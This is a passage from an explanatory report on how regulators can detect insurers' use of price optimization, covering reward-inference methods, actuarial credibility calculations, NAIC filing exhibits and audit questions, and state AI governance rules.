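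Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity doesn't matter if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome. A regulator who enforces a rule about unequal prices can act on the $100 difference between A and B without knowing what the insurer was maximizing. But under a definition like Florida's, the regulator has to rule out the cautious actuary. Predicting next year's prices is harder, because candidates that agree now may diverge when conditions change. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another, at least when rewards may depend on which situation the agent reaches next. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, since two reward functions can produce identical outputs in training and very different behavior later.

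When an agent always takes the best action, its behavior also doesn't show how close the alternatives came. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. They offer a resolution for agents that choose partly at random, with the frequency of each action reflecting its value. An insurer files only the winning set of prices, but optimization software scores many sets before it finds that one. If the insurer has kept those scores, an investigator can see which sets scored high.

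Behavior depends on beliefs as well as goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. They construct two internal models for the system that both match everything an observer has seen. If patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the system would choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. In other cases, they show, an observer can prove that the agent won't take a particular action. An insurer's prices can be ambiguous in the same way, since it may charge one customer more because it believes the customer will stay or because it believes the customer will cost more to insure. An investigator who wants to predict the insurer's next prices needs its cost and retention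 models as well as its objective.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure this ambiguity. They trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a known scoring rule, then tried to infer the rule by comparing the outputs of the trained and original models on the same prompts. The insurance equivalent would be to compare each customer's optimized price with the cost-based price. Their method gives a probability distribution over possible rules, which they narrowed in five rounds of data. When they used the first round's estimate to train the original model, it avoided toxic words by producing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Estimates from later rounds worked about as well as the true rule. This is good evidence that the method can recover an objective of the kind it searches for. But it considers only weighted sums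 of features fixed in advance, so if the real objective is of another kind, more data could make the auditor confident in a wrong answer. Insurance investigators face the same danger if their list of candidates omits the insurer's actual aim.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that eliminating all ambiguity will never be realistic, "except possibly in very narrow domains". An optimizer with documented settings may be such a domain if the investigator can run it.

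### Three tests

One test is to match customers on expected cost and compare their prices. It requires the price each customer pays and a cost estimate that does not depend on the insurer's selected relativities. The test can raise a false alarm if the cost estimate omits a relevant factor, such as how far each customer drives, or if a cap on an earlier price change still limits one customer's price. It can also miss optimization. For example, a profit-maximizing insurer charges two matched customers the same $1,000 when that is the upper limit on price. If the insurer has already raised its indicated prices for customers who are unlikely to switch, an investigator who uses those prices to estimate cost will match loyal customers with customers who actually cost more.

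A regression uses the variation across many customers or classes:

selected price / indicated price = a + b × predicted elasticity

If b is negative, less sensitive customers pay more relative to cost. A has a ratio of 1.00 and an elasticity of about 0.19 at $900, while B has a ratio of 0.90 and an elasticity of about 1.89. A line can be drawn through any two points, so a real test needs many classes. For each class, the investigator needs the current, indicated and selected prices, and an elasticity estimate from either the insurer's retention model or its records of past renewal offers.

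The cautious actuary could also produce a negative b if towns with more claims data have more loyal customers. Separating increases from decreases helps tell the two explanations apart. Suppose A and B each pay $1,000 now, each has an indicated price of $900, and their new prices must again total $1,900. The actuary trusts the data in A's town and gives A the full decrease, so A's ratio is 1.00 and B's is 1.11. An insurer that maximizes renewals gives the decrease to B, who might otherwise leave, so A's ratio is 1.11 and B's is 1.00. Caution therefore makes b negative for increases and positive for decreases, whereas optimization makes it negative for both.

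Random errors in elasticity estimates pull b toward zero and can hide a real effect. Renewal rates are a poor substitute for these estimates, because customers who seldom leave may still be sensitive to price. In an example from Guven and McPhail, the most and least loyal customers both responded little to price, and those in the middle responded most. Price can also affect loyalty. Customers who pay less than their indicated price may stay for that reason, which makes loyal customers look well treated even if the insurer is exploiting the loyalty of others.

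The most direct test is to rerun the optimizer without the suspect input. For A and B, an investigator would replace both renewal curves with their average, 0.95 − 0.0011 × (p − 900), and leave everything else unchanged. Every permitted split of the $1,900 then gives 1.79 expected renewals, so an insurer that maximizes renewals has no reason to charge A more. An insurer that maximizes profit would charge both $950. The investigator can therefore attribute A's extra $50 and B's $50 saving to the predicted difference in how they respond to price. The test requires the software, its input data, the cost and retention models, the objective, every constraint and a record of any manual changes to the output. The NAIC's suggested questions for insurers cover some of these items, including what a model maximizes or minimizes and the minimum and maximum of each constrained variable.

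A rerun can falsely suggest a forbidden objective or miss a real one. When several solutions score equally, the software may return any of them, so a price can change even if the input didn't matter. The input may also have had a lawful use, such as forecasting expenses. A rerun can miss a forbidden objective if an investigator removes years with the insurer and the insurer then refits its retention model, because age and territory may supply much of the same information. The insurer may also have used inertia to choose the constraints, for example by setting lower caps in towns where customers shop around, and a rerun that keeps those caps will reproduce their effect. Finally, the analysts described earlier, who adjust territory prices by trial and error, would pass because they have no elasticity estimate to remove, so rerunning their pricing model would return the same prices.

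## Actuarial justification and how far a price may depart from it

Comparing an insurer's prices with its costs requires a price calculated from cost alone. Insurers calculate this price, called the indicated price, from claims records. Actuaries make several choices in the calculation, and reasonable choices can lead to quite different prices.

### From claims to an indicated relativity

These invented figures show how an actuary might arrive at the territory relativity of 1.40 in the earlier example of the two towns. Over three years, drivers in the first town made 481 claims. These cost the insurer $588 a year per insured car, compared with $350 in the base territory, whose relativity is 1.00. The ratio is 1.68, but this overstates the effect of location because the town also has more young drivers and more drivers with poor records, who cost more wherever they live.

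To separate these effects, actuaries often fit a generalized linear model, which estimates the relativities of all the rating factors at once. A common version sets them so that total predicted claims costs equal total actual costs in each category. Suppose that, based on their ages and records alone, the town's drivers should cost 12 percent more than those in the base territory, or $350 × 1.12 = $392. They actually cost $588, so the model's territory relativity is 588 / 392 = 1.50.

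The actuary then decides how far to trust that number. Credibility is the predictive value that an actuary attaches to a body of data, expressed here as a weight between 0 and 1. One traditional rule gives full weight to a group with 1,082 claims, because with that many the count will fall within 5 percent of its expected value 90 percent of the time. A smaller group gets the square root of its share:

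√(481 / 1,082) = 0.67

The remaining weight goes to some other estimate, which actuaries call the complement of credibility. If the actuary uses the current relativity of 1.20, the indicated relativity is:

0.67 × 1.50 + 0.33 × 1.20 = 1.40

The actuary could instead have used the relativity of the surrounding region, say 1.35. The 1,082-claim rule is also debatable, because it is based only on the number of claims, not their size. If claim sizes vary so widely that their standard deviation is twice the mean, the same precision for total costs requires 5,412 claims, and the town's weight falls to 0.30. The table shows the indicated relativity under each combination and the resulting price for the driver in the earlier example.

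| Claims needed for full weight | Complement: current relativity (1.20) | Complement: regional relativity (1.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,082 | 1.40, or $840 | 1.45, or $870 |
| 5,412 | 1.29, or $774 | 1.39, or $834 |

An actuary could defend any of the four methods, so a manager who knew that the town's drivers rarely switch insurers could ask for the one that gives $870. The indicated price would then already include the demand adjustment, and a selected price of $870 would match it exactly. To catch this, an auditor would have to check whether the insurer used the same method in every town.

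Chance affects the result even when the method is fixed. Because claim sizes vary so much, the standard error of the model's relativity is about 10 percent, and a 95 percent confidence interval around 1.50 runs from about 1.23 to 1.83. Applying the same credibility weighting to those endpoints gives relativities of 1.22 and 1.62, or prices of $732 and $972. The insurer's selected prices for the two towns, $750 and $828, are both within this range.

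The NAIC left each state to consider whether an indication is a single estimate or any value within a confidence interval around that estimate. If any value in the interval counts, a regulator who looks only for departures from the indication will find none in either town's price. This reading also gives insurers the most freedom over price where they know least about cost, because the interval is widest where they have the fewest claims.

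### What actuaries must justify

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) is the main account of what a rate should be. Its first principle is that a rate estimates the expected value of future costs. The second and third are that a rate provides for all the costs of transferring risk to the insurer, and for the costs of each individual transfer. The fourth is that a rate is reasonable and passes the three tests in state rating laws if it is an actuarially sound estimate of those costs. Actuaries may use judgment throughout, but should document it and be ready to disclose it.

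Read strictly, the fourth principle describes rates that pass the test but does not specify whether a rate set another way fails it. The statement also covers only the estimation of costs, and it ends by stating that "other business considerations are also a part of ratemaking". An insurer can cite that sentence to defend selecting a price that differs from the indicated one. Regulators have nevertheless relied on the principles. In its 2015 advisory on price optimization, Washington's regulator described the state's law in almost the same words as the fourth principle and concluded that rates must be based on cost.

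The society's board rescinded the statement in December 2020, arguing that the principles duplicated the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs), the professional rules for US actuaries. The Consumer Federation of America's *Actuary Group Criticized for Deleting Ratemaking Principles Despite Opposition From Regulators* (2021) replied that no ASOP deals with final rates. The federation's J. Robert Hunter, himself a member of the society, charged that the board had created a loophole for actuaries to call optimized final rates "actuarially sound", according to Carrier Management (2021). The NAIC's actuarial task force voted unanimously to ask the society to reinstate the statement.

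On April 1, 2021, the Casualty Actuarial Society's board confirmed its decision to withdraw its ratemaking principles, but it reversed that decision on May 7 (Insurance Journal, 2021). The board had heard that members often cite the principles in rate filings, litigation and expert testimony, according to the society's *CAS Board Agrees to Reinstate Ratemaking Principles*. The principles are now available "for reference for U.S.-regulated ratemaking", a lesser status than before.

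The Consumer Federation was right about the gap in the ASOPs. The closest standard to the calculation above is ASOP 53, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Estimating Future Costs for Prospective Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention* (2017). It has applied since August 2018 and covers only cost estimates. The board had begun a broader ratemaking standard but found that actuaries disagreed too much about matters such as price optimization. It promised to consider a separate standard on rate filings, but its *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists no such project for property and casualty insurance.

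ASOP 53 also lets actuaries choose the intended measure of an estimate, which may be the mean, a percentile, or the high or low end of a range of reasonably possible outcomes, as long as they disclose the choice. The methods should have no known significant bias "in the aggregate". Read literally, this would not rule out estimates that were too high in one town and too low in another by the same total amount.

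Three other standards apply to the stages of the work:

- **ASOP 12**, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), treats rates as equitable if differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. The actuary must be able to show that a characteristic is related to cost, but doesn't have to show that it causes the cost.
- **ASOP 41**, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Communications* (2010), says that a report should be clear enough for another qualified actuary to appraise whether the work is reasonable. It should also identify who is responsible for each material assumption and method.
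- **ASOP 56**, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Modeling*, has applied since October 2020. Actuaries should understand a model's purpose, test it, and consider whether it fits past data so closely that it will predict new data badly.

An insurer could follow all three standards and still optimize its prices. Territory satisfies ASOP 12 because it is related to cost, even if the insurer also uses it as a proxy for customer inertia. Under ASOP 41, if a manager chooses the complement of credibility and the actuary finds the choice reasonable, the actuary has no duty to disclose who made it. ASOP 56 is broad enough to cover a retention model, since its definition of a model's output includes "behavioral expectations". But its requirements are about whether the model works. A retention model that passes every test in the standard predicts renewals well, which makes it more useful for raising loyal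 customers' prices.

The Actuarial Standards Board is revising ASOPs 12 and 41 but had adopted neither new version by mid-2026. It took comments on a third draft of ASOP 41 until June 1, 2026. Its January 2024 draft of ASOP 12 would require an actuary to have a rational explanation of why the link between a characteristic and the risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". Under the draft, actuaries should also consider unintended bias, defined as effects that nobody designed the classification to have. That definition would not cover a deliberate surcharge on loyal customers.

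### Departures that regulators accept

In paragraph 46 of the white paper, the NAIC recommends that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage, except for temporary differences between new and renewing customers while the insurer phases in a change. In paragraph 47, it allows insurers some flexibility in selecting rating factors, because an actuarial indication is only an estimate and some judgment is inevitable.

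A selection between the current and the indicated value is acceptable if it reflects expected losses and expenses. For the first town, that range runs from 1.20 to 1.40. A value outside the range may also be acceptable if the insurer discloses it and shows that it is consistent with actuarial principles and standards. The region's experience could support 1.45, but 1.15 would be hard to support because the town's own claims and the region's both indicate an increase.

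Paragraph 47 also covers caps. The NAIC understood that customers usually reach the full premium within three renewals. Under a 6 percent cap, a driver who pays $720 and has an indicated price of $840 would reach that price at the third renewal, paying $763, $809 and then $840. Under a 5 percent cap, the driver would still be paying $833 after the third renewal.

Regulators should consider how long a cap lasts, how tight it is, and whether it raises other customers' prices. At the first renewal, the 6 percent cap costs the insurer about $77 for each such driver. If a quarter of its customers are such drivers and it recovers the money from the rest, the rest each pay about $26 more. An auditor who compared only prices and costs might mistake that $26 for a surcharge for loyalty.

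Under paragraph 49, an insurer may use sophisticated analysis to create a great many classes, provided that they are cost-based and not too small to be statistically reliable. If the insurer splits the first town into 12 neighbourhoods with about 40 claims each, the 1,082-claim rule gives each neighbourhood's own data a weight of only 0.19. Before credibility weighting, the 95 percent confidence interval for a neighbourhood's relativity would run from half the estimate to twice it. Small classes therefore make it easier to hide a demand adjustment, since almost any selected price would fall within statistical error.

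### Judgment and the demand term

Actuaries supported the insurers' argument that selecting a price had always involved more than cost. In April 2015, the American Academy of Actuaries (2015) proposed a table comparing the traditional approach with price optimization. In the table, insurers using either approach adjust cost-based relativities for competition, demand, marketing objectives and regulation. The approaches differ only in that the traditional one assesses these factors qualitatively and price optimization assesses them quantitatively. The Academy also pointed out that an insurer can build a retention model without optimizing anything, and that rating plans had become hard to review for reasons unrelated to optimization.

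In a 2016 series for Carrier Management, James Lynch, then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, also wrote that cost-based pricing includes business judgment. He was not a neutral observer, because Allstate had asked him to review its rating plan and write about it, but the NAIC's account of past practice supports him on this point.

The NAIC adopted a revised version of the Academy's table. In it, the traditional approach rests on the insurer's judgment, while price optimization uses "automatic, systematic analysis" informed partly by data unrelated to risk. This description is closer to the consumer groups' view that optimization adds a systematic demand term to the price.

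The groups' claim that this term is new is weaker than their claim that it has no basis in cost. If a manager in 1995 raised a town's relativity because its drivers seldom switched insurers, that increase had no basis in cost either. The insurers' history shows that regulators tolerated or overlooked such judgments, but it does not establish whether those judgments were legal.

Hartwig defended optimization as bringing "more precision" to pricing, and a model applies the same reasoning to every class. Whether customers benefit depends on that reasoning. Suppose managers adjust prices by hunch and are wrong by about 3 percent in a random direction at each filing. Over ten filings, the errors in any one town mostly cancel, leaving an average of around 1 percent. An optimizer that adds 3 percent wherever customers are reluctant to leave adds it at every filing, so the average stays at 3 percent.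 Hunches can also be biased. A manager who believes that rural customers are loyal will keep setting their prices too high.

Another argument relied on the difference between a rate and a price. In October 2015, the American Academy of Actuaries asked the NAIC to use "rate" for the actuarial estimate of cost and "price" for what management may decide to charge. An insurer could argue from this that the law on rates limits its actuaries' estimates but not what its managers charge. The NAIC adopted the distinction, but its definition of a rate includes the base rate and the rating factors that adjust it. Under the white paper, a relativity that an optimizer selects is therefore part of the rate and has to reflect cost.

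### What a selection inside the range reveals

The two towns each have a current relativity of 1.20 and an indicated relativity of 1.40. The insurer moved the first town a quarter of the way, to 1.25, and the second nine tenths of the way, to 1.38. Both selections are within the range in paragraph 47. An auditor who looks at either town alone cannot tell why the insurer chose its relativity, because caution, competition or a retention model could each have produced it.

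Comparing the two towns is more informative. Any rule that used only the current and indicated relativities would have treated them alike. Moving each halfway, for instance, gives 1.30 in both. Thin data is also a poor explanation, because the actuary has already allowed for it through credibility weighting, and holding back further in the first town would count the same uncertainty twice. The insurer must have used some other information or chosen arbitrarily, and paragraph 47 requires considerations that reflect expected losses and expenses.

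The insurer may have had a lawful reason, such as expecting a new highway junction to cause more accidents in the second town, which past claims could not show. An auditor can check this forecast against later claims. Drivers in the second town will cost more to insure than those in the first if the forecast was right, but there is no reason to expect a difference if the insurer was responding to customer inertia.

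An auditor could learn little from one pair of towns. The selected relativities differ by about 10 percent, but if both towns have around 481 claims in the later period, chance alone gives the difference in claims costs a standard error of about 14 percent. With 100 such pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 1.4 percent, so a real 10 percent gap would be obvious. If no gap appeared, the auditor would know that the insurer's departures had not anticipated costs, but not whether the insurer had made them because of customer inertia, competition or bad forecasting. The check also takes years, during which customers pay the selected prices. To get an answer sooner, the auditor has to ask how the insurer made its selections.

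## What reviewers ask for and see in a rate filing

The state analyst or actuary who reviews an insurer's rate filing is usually the person best placed to ask about price optimization. The reviewer can question the insurer, demand documents and, in a prior-approval state, delay the new prices until the answers are satisfactory. But the filing is the insurer's own account of its pricing. It normally describes the model that predicts claims, but may leave out the software that helped choose the final prices.

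### From submission to decision

Insurers submit their rates through the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF), which every US jurisdiction licenses. According to a draft NAIC review manual (2025), regulators can see only the filings in their own state. A reviewer puzzled by the two towns therefore can't look up how the same insurer treated similar towns in another state.

The filing for the two towns would contain the new rates and rules, an actuarial memorandum explaining the analysis, and exhibits with the supporting figures. If a predictive model supports the relativities, the reviewer needs to see the model too. The Nevada Division of Insurance's *A Regulatory Vantage Point* states that Nevada cannot approve a model unless the modeler files it in SERFF. Most of the models Nevada reviews are credit-based insurance scores, and the rest deal with driving behavior, location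 and catastrophes, not retention.

The reviewer then sends objections, which are written questions or notices that the filing may not comply with the law. For the two towns, the reviewer might point out that one relativity moved a quarter of the way to its indicated value and the other moved nine tenths of the way. The insurer might reply that it considered its competitive position in each town and wanted to limit disruption to policyholders. The reviewer can accept this reply, ask for the analysis behind it, or object again, but some states have to respond to a filing within a fixed period, often 30 days. The review ends when the reviewer approves or disapproves the filing, or when the insurer withdraws it, in which case there is no ruling on whether the prices were lawful.

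### What the proposed exhibits could expose

Appendix C of the NAIC's white paper on price optimization lists draft requirements that states could add to their filing rules. The most basic is an exhibit that shows the current, indicated and selected values side by side. A reviewer can use it to calculate how far the insurer moved each relativity toward its indicated value. If a plan has 60 territories and the insurer moved all of them about halfway, it probably followed a simple rule. If the fractions range from a tenth to nine tenths, something else guided the selections. The reviewer would also need renewal rates by territory to check whether that was customer inertia, but Appendix C doesn't specifically mention them.

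Insurers would also have to explain each departure from an indicated value. A single explanation is easy to write and hard to refute, but a reviewer can check 60 of them for consistency. If the insurer attributes the small increase in the first town to limited data, the reviewer can look for towns with even fewer claims where it took the full increase. Insurers would also have to justify in detail any difference between the prices for new and existing customers. This would expose an insurer that charges renewing customers more than new customers with the same risk profile, but it would miss the optimization in the two towns, where both groups pay the same.

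The most direct item in Appendix C is a declaration of any demand model the insurer used in selecting rates, along with the constraints. It relies entirely on the insurer to be honest. Elsewhere in the white paper, the NAIC listed a stronger option that it left out of Appendix C. Under that option, the insurer would report which rating factors price optimization affected, by how much, and what the cumulative effect was on existing customers and applicants. To produce these figures, the insurer would have to work out what it would have filed without optimization. This is essentially the rerun test described earlier, except that the insurer runs it.

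An actuary can truthfully sign some attestations even when prices have been optimized. The NAIC suggested three statements that a state might require: that the proposed rates are within a reasonable range of the cost-based indications, that the indications are cost-based, and that they rest on a sound actuarial method. The last two concern only the indications, so an actuary could truthfully sign them while a manager optimized the selected prices. The first would probably be true of the two towns as well. A fourth statement, again only in the body of the paper, would have an actuary certify that the filing documents every consideration other than cost that affected the rates. An actuary who knew about the retention model could not honestly sign this without disclosing it, but one whose manager ran the model after the actuarial work was finished might sign in good faith.

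A disruption report shows how many policyholders would get each percentage change in premium when they renew under the new plan. In the two towns, the changes would be 4 percent and 15 percent. An optimizer often pushes prices to the limits set for it, so thousands of customers with exactly the same increase may reveal a constraint, though an ordinary cap produces the same cluster. The report also doesn't describe the customers it counts. If it gave the average number of years with the insurer for each size of increase, a reviewer could at least see whether the largest increases fell on long-standing customers.

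The NAIC also suggested that insurers chart the distribution of expected loss ratios (expected claims as a share of premium) at current and proposed prices. If the distribution is wider at the proposed prices, some customers may be subsidizing others more than before. The table adds a third and fourth town to the earlier example and sets claims at 65 percent of each indicated price.

| Town | Indicated price | Current price | Loss ratio now | Proposed price | Loss ratio after |
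|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $840 | $720 | 75.8% | $750 | 72.8% |
| Second | $840 | $720 | 75.8% | $828 | 65.9% |
| Third | $640 | $720 | 57.8% | $700 | 59.4% |
| Fourth | $640 | $720 | 57.8% | $650 | 64.0% |

The chart would work well if the insurer covered only the first two towns, because both start at 75.8 percent and the proposed prices would put them seven points apart. With all four towns, the range narrows from 18 points to about 13 because every price moves toward cost. The reviewer would see an improvement, even though the insurer charges different prices within each pair of towns with equal costs. The NAIC cautioned that changes in an insurer's mix of business can affect the result. The expected claims come from the insurer's own analysis, so a cost model that already favors customers who shop around would make the chart look better than it should.

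### Asking what the model maximizes

All of these exhibits describe prices, costs or inputs. Appendix D of the white paper addresses the objective more directly, with eight questions that a reviewer could ask an insurer. The first is about the model "used to select rates and rating factors that differ from the indicated". This selection comes after the cost analysis and is where optimization takes place. The next question is what the model maximizes or minimizes, with underwriting profit and retention as examples. The insurer should then identify each constrained variable and its minimum and maximum.

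The insurer in the two towns could answer that it maximizes the coming year's expected profit, chooses between $750 and $828 in each town, and keeps the average price at or below $789. The law lets insurers earn a profit, but a reviewer who considers this objective together with the constraints and costs can infer that a demand model exists, even if the insurer described its inputs only as "market data". The two towns cost the same to insure and have equal numbers of drivers, so if the insurer expected drivers in both towns to react alike to prices, it would expect the same profit whichever town got the higher price. It must prefer to charge the second town more because it expects drivers there to react differently.

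An insurer can often restate an objective as a constraint, or a constraint as an objective. Asking for both also means that an insurer with a retention target has to name it in one answer or the other. Reviewers later ask whether each input variable also appears in the rating plan. This would reveal, for example, that complaint records influence prices without being a rating factor.

The eight questions don't cover why the insurer chose its constraints, whether anyone changed the output by hand, or what prices the software would return without a particular input. An insurer could therefore state a harmless objective and still build customer inertia into its caps. The questions are also only suggestions, and the NAIC told regulators to weigh the costs to insurers before deciding how many to ask.

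In March 2015, New York's regulator questioned property and casualty insurers outside any filing and gave them four weeks to answer. Such an inquiry reaches insurers that already use optimized prices and have no new filing pending.

### Disclosure rules in Vermont and Connecticut

Vermont's June 2015 bulletin requires insurers to state in every personal lines filing, on SERFF's general information page, whether they use factors unrelated to risk, such as price elasticity, to help determine the final premium. The reviewer can therefore see the answer before opening the exhibits. According to Insurance Journal, a spokesperson denied that the state had banned price optimization and said the bulletin was aimed only at price elasticity. However, the required disclosure covers any factor unrelated to risk, and elasticity is only one example.

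Connecticut threatened to discipline insurers that concealed price optimization. According to Insurance Journal, it also gave insurers that were optimizing prices 60 days from December 4, 2015, to submit revised filings without the offending factors.

These disclosure rules make concealment easier to prosecute than optimization itself. An investigator trying to show that an insurer aimed to exploit loyal customers has to rule out caution, competition and other lawful motives. The investigator can show that the insurer answered Vermont's question falsely with just evidence that it used a retention model to select its prices. An insurer that was never asked makes no false statement by staying silent. Disclosure rules are therefore useful even if dishonest insurers ignore them, as long as someone later obtains the internal records.

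Orders to stop optimizing can also produce evidence. Maryland gave insurers until January 1, 2015, to resubmit compliant rates, and Ohio set a deadline of June 30. If an insurer changed nothing else in the new filing, a reviewer could compare its old and new relativities to see how much optimization had altered them. California let insurers remove the effect in their next filing, which would normally also include newer claims data, so a reviewer there would find it harder to tell which changes came from removing optimization and which from the new data.

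### What reviewers could not check

By late 2015, many states had received no filing that listed price optimization as part of the rating process. The NAIC acknowledged that regulators must rely on insurers for accurate and complete information about indicated rates and the adjustments to them. Regulators also lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' models and calculations independently. The volume of material made it even harder to work out what an optimizer had done.

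In April 2018 the Consumer Federation of America (2018) wrote to the twenty departments that had issued bulletins. It asked each department whether insurers had removed unlawful techniques from their rating plans, and whether the department had identified any or rejected a filing because of them. It also asked whether the department had the resources to detect price optimization, whether its rules provided enough transparency to find evidence, and what difficulties its staff had met. In a companion letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2018) asked states without a bulletin what they were doing to make sure that insurers complied with the NAIC's recommendations.

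Published documents partly answer some of these questions. The best-documented case of detection is an Allstate filing in Maryland, which the next section examines. The NAIC wrote in 2020 that many state departments have no actuaries of their own to review predictive models, or little capacity to hire outside ones. Transparency varies by state because Appendix C and most of the NAIC's other guidance are optional.

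Confidentiality limits who besides the regulator can check a filing. Each state decides which parts the public may see, and an insurer's contract with a software vendor may also prevent it from publishing details of a model. The NAIC's standard agreement for helping states with reviews relies on a state law that protects review documents from subpoena and from discovery in civil lawsuits. Insurers have an interest in this protection because a competitor could copy a cost model that took years to build. But it also covers any evidence of a hidden objective, so consumer groups and customers who sue may see the final relativities without the insurer's explanation for them.

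### The NAIC's 2020 guide to predictive models

The NAIC tried to close the skills gap with *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, a white paper on how to review generalized linear models in car and home insurance. The NAIC's actuarial task force adopted it in September 2020, and the full membership did so in April 2021. The paper lists 79 pieces of information that a reviewer might need, according to a presentation by the NAIC (2021), and ranks them from Level 1, needed at the outset, to Level 4, for cases that raise serious concerns.

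R Street (2019), a free-market think tank, objected that an earlier draft proposed new rating standards and recommended collecting information that could breach confidentiality and trade secrets. Its *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* complained that Maine had already begun demanding previously undisclosed details of models that use credit-based scores. The NAIC estimated that insurers should already have internal documentation for more than half of the items.

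The guide's requests reveal less about a hidden objective than its length suggests. One Level 1 item is the model's target variable, which the NAIC calls key to understanding the purpose of the model. The target variable is the quantity a model predicts, which is different from the objective an optimizer maximizes. An insurer could truthfully report that its cost model's target is claims cost per insured car, and the reviewer would learn nothing about software that adjusted the prices afterwards. Another Level 1 item is a description of each model's role in the rating system, but the guide specifies that this does not mean "an overarching statement of the model's goal".

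Reviewers are most likely to uncover an optimizer by requesting documentation of all calculations, judgments and adjustments that connect the indicated values to the selected ones. This request is also at Level 1, and an honest insurer could hardly answer it without mentioning a retention model. A companion item compares the current, indicated and selected relativities and requires an explanation if a selection moves away from the indicated value. Neither town's relativity would need an explanation, since both moved toward 1.40.

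The guidance names price optimization for only one of the 79 items, a list of variables that the insurer considered but left out of its final model. The NAIC wanted reviewers to notice variables that predict cost but that an insurer rejects for other reasons. In the earlier example, expected cost starts at $900 and falls by $10 for each year a customer stays. If the average customer has stayed five years, and we set aside expenses and profit, an insurer that leaves tenure out of its cost model would calculate an indicated price of $850 for everyone. A customer of ten years, whose expected cost is $800, would overpay by $50. The side-by-side exhibit could show every selected price equal to its indicated price, but the list of rejected variables would show that the insurer had left out tenure.

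But that list is a Level 4 item, so reviewers would typically request it only if they already had serious concerns about the model. In this example, the other exhibits would give them little reason for concern.

The guide also covers the effects on customers. The reviewer can ask what management did to soften increases at renewal, and the NAIC warns that some of these measures may substantially weaken the link between premiums and expected costs. The guide again assigns Level 4 to a request for the five rating variables that contribute most to large premium changes. These questions help a reviewer find unusual outcomes, but Appendix D, written five years earlier, is still the more direct guide to their causes.

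### A shared review service

States that lack modeling expertise can ask NAIC staff for a free technical report on an insurer's model, a service that grew out of a decision in April 2018. Staff add each confidential report to a database open to regulators in every state that has signed the agreement. A reviewer can therefore check whether another state has already examined the same model, which partly makes up for the restrictions on SERFF.

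The staff do not draft objections or recommend that a state accept or reject a model. They also do not test whether a model's results correlate with characteristics that insurers may not legally use. The 2025 draft manual would limit reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors that operate in at least ten states, with some exceptions, and would allow each state two initial reviews a month. The restriction to large insurers may do little harm to the detection of price optimization, since nearly half of the large insurers in Earnix's 2013 survey were already optimizing prices.

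The manual also gives low priority to comparison reports, which compare an insurer's model in one state with its model in another. Staff will write one only if they have time within 30 days of the request. These could be the most useful reports for detecting a hidden objective, because they would show how the same insurer behaves under different conditions. But they would have to cover the selected relativities as well as the cost model.

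The reviews started from the guidance in the 2020 paper, so they also focus on how well a model predicts cost. The actuarial task force could easily change this, because under the draft manual it can ask staff to answer specific policy questions in every review. If it chose the questions in Appendix D about what a model maximizes and under which constraints, staff would raise them with most of the country's largest insurers.

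### New rules on insurers' use of AI

The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 says that insurers should maintain a written program for governing AI in every part of their business. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it. It gives regulators a reason to ask who approved a pricing system and how the insurer tests it. But good governance doesn't prove that the system's objective is lawful, since an insurer could carefully document, test and approve an optimizer that charges loyal customers more.

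The NAIC is putting the bulletin into practice with an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, according to AIF, a think tank on institutional investment. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes the tool's four exhibits. They cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. The exhibit on high-risk systems is the natural place for regulators to ask what a pricing system maximizes.

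Twelve states planned to test the NAIC's AI evaluation tool between March and September 2026. Eight of them, including California, Florida and Maryland, were on Insurance Journal's 2015 list of jurisdictions that prohibited or restricted price optimization, so they already had a legal reason to ask about objectives. The tool is optional for regulators in market conduct examinations, which are inspections of how an insurer treats its customers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. An examiner can request internal records that an insurer would never put in a rate filing. Trade groups wanted the pilot to be voluntary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. A commissioner replied that the NAIC has no authority to impose it on states, according to minutes the NAIC published.

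The tool's coverage depends partly on how AI is defined. A retention model can be an ordinary logistic regression, and the optimizer may use linear or integer programming. These techniques are decades old, so an insurer might leave both the model and the optimizer out of its AI inventory. In September 2026 the NAIC expanded the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. That makes it harder to justify leaving out a retention model, but an optimizer that doesn't learn from data could still fall outside the definition. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* reported that the working group expected to release version 5.0 of the tool for 30 days of comment that month, and Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* gives the tool's new name as the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

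Colorado and New York have their own rules, mainly about outcomes for protected groups. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and similar characteristics. In a 2024 circular letter, New York's regulator told insurers to test AI systems used in underwriting and pricing for unfair discrimination. Tests for racial disparities could catch price optimization if the customers who rarely switch insurers belong disproportionately to one group, but if they are spread evenly across groups, an insurer could charge all of them more and still pass.

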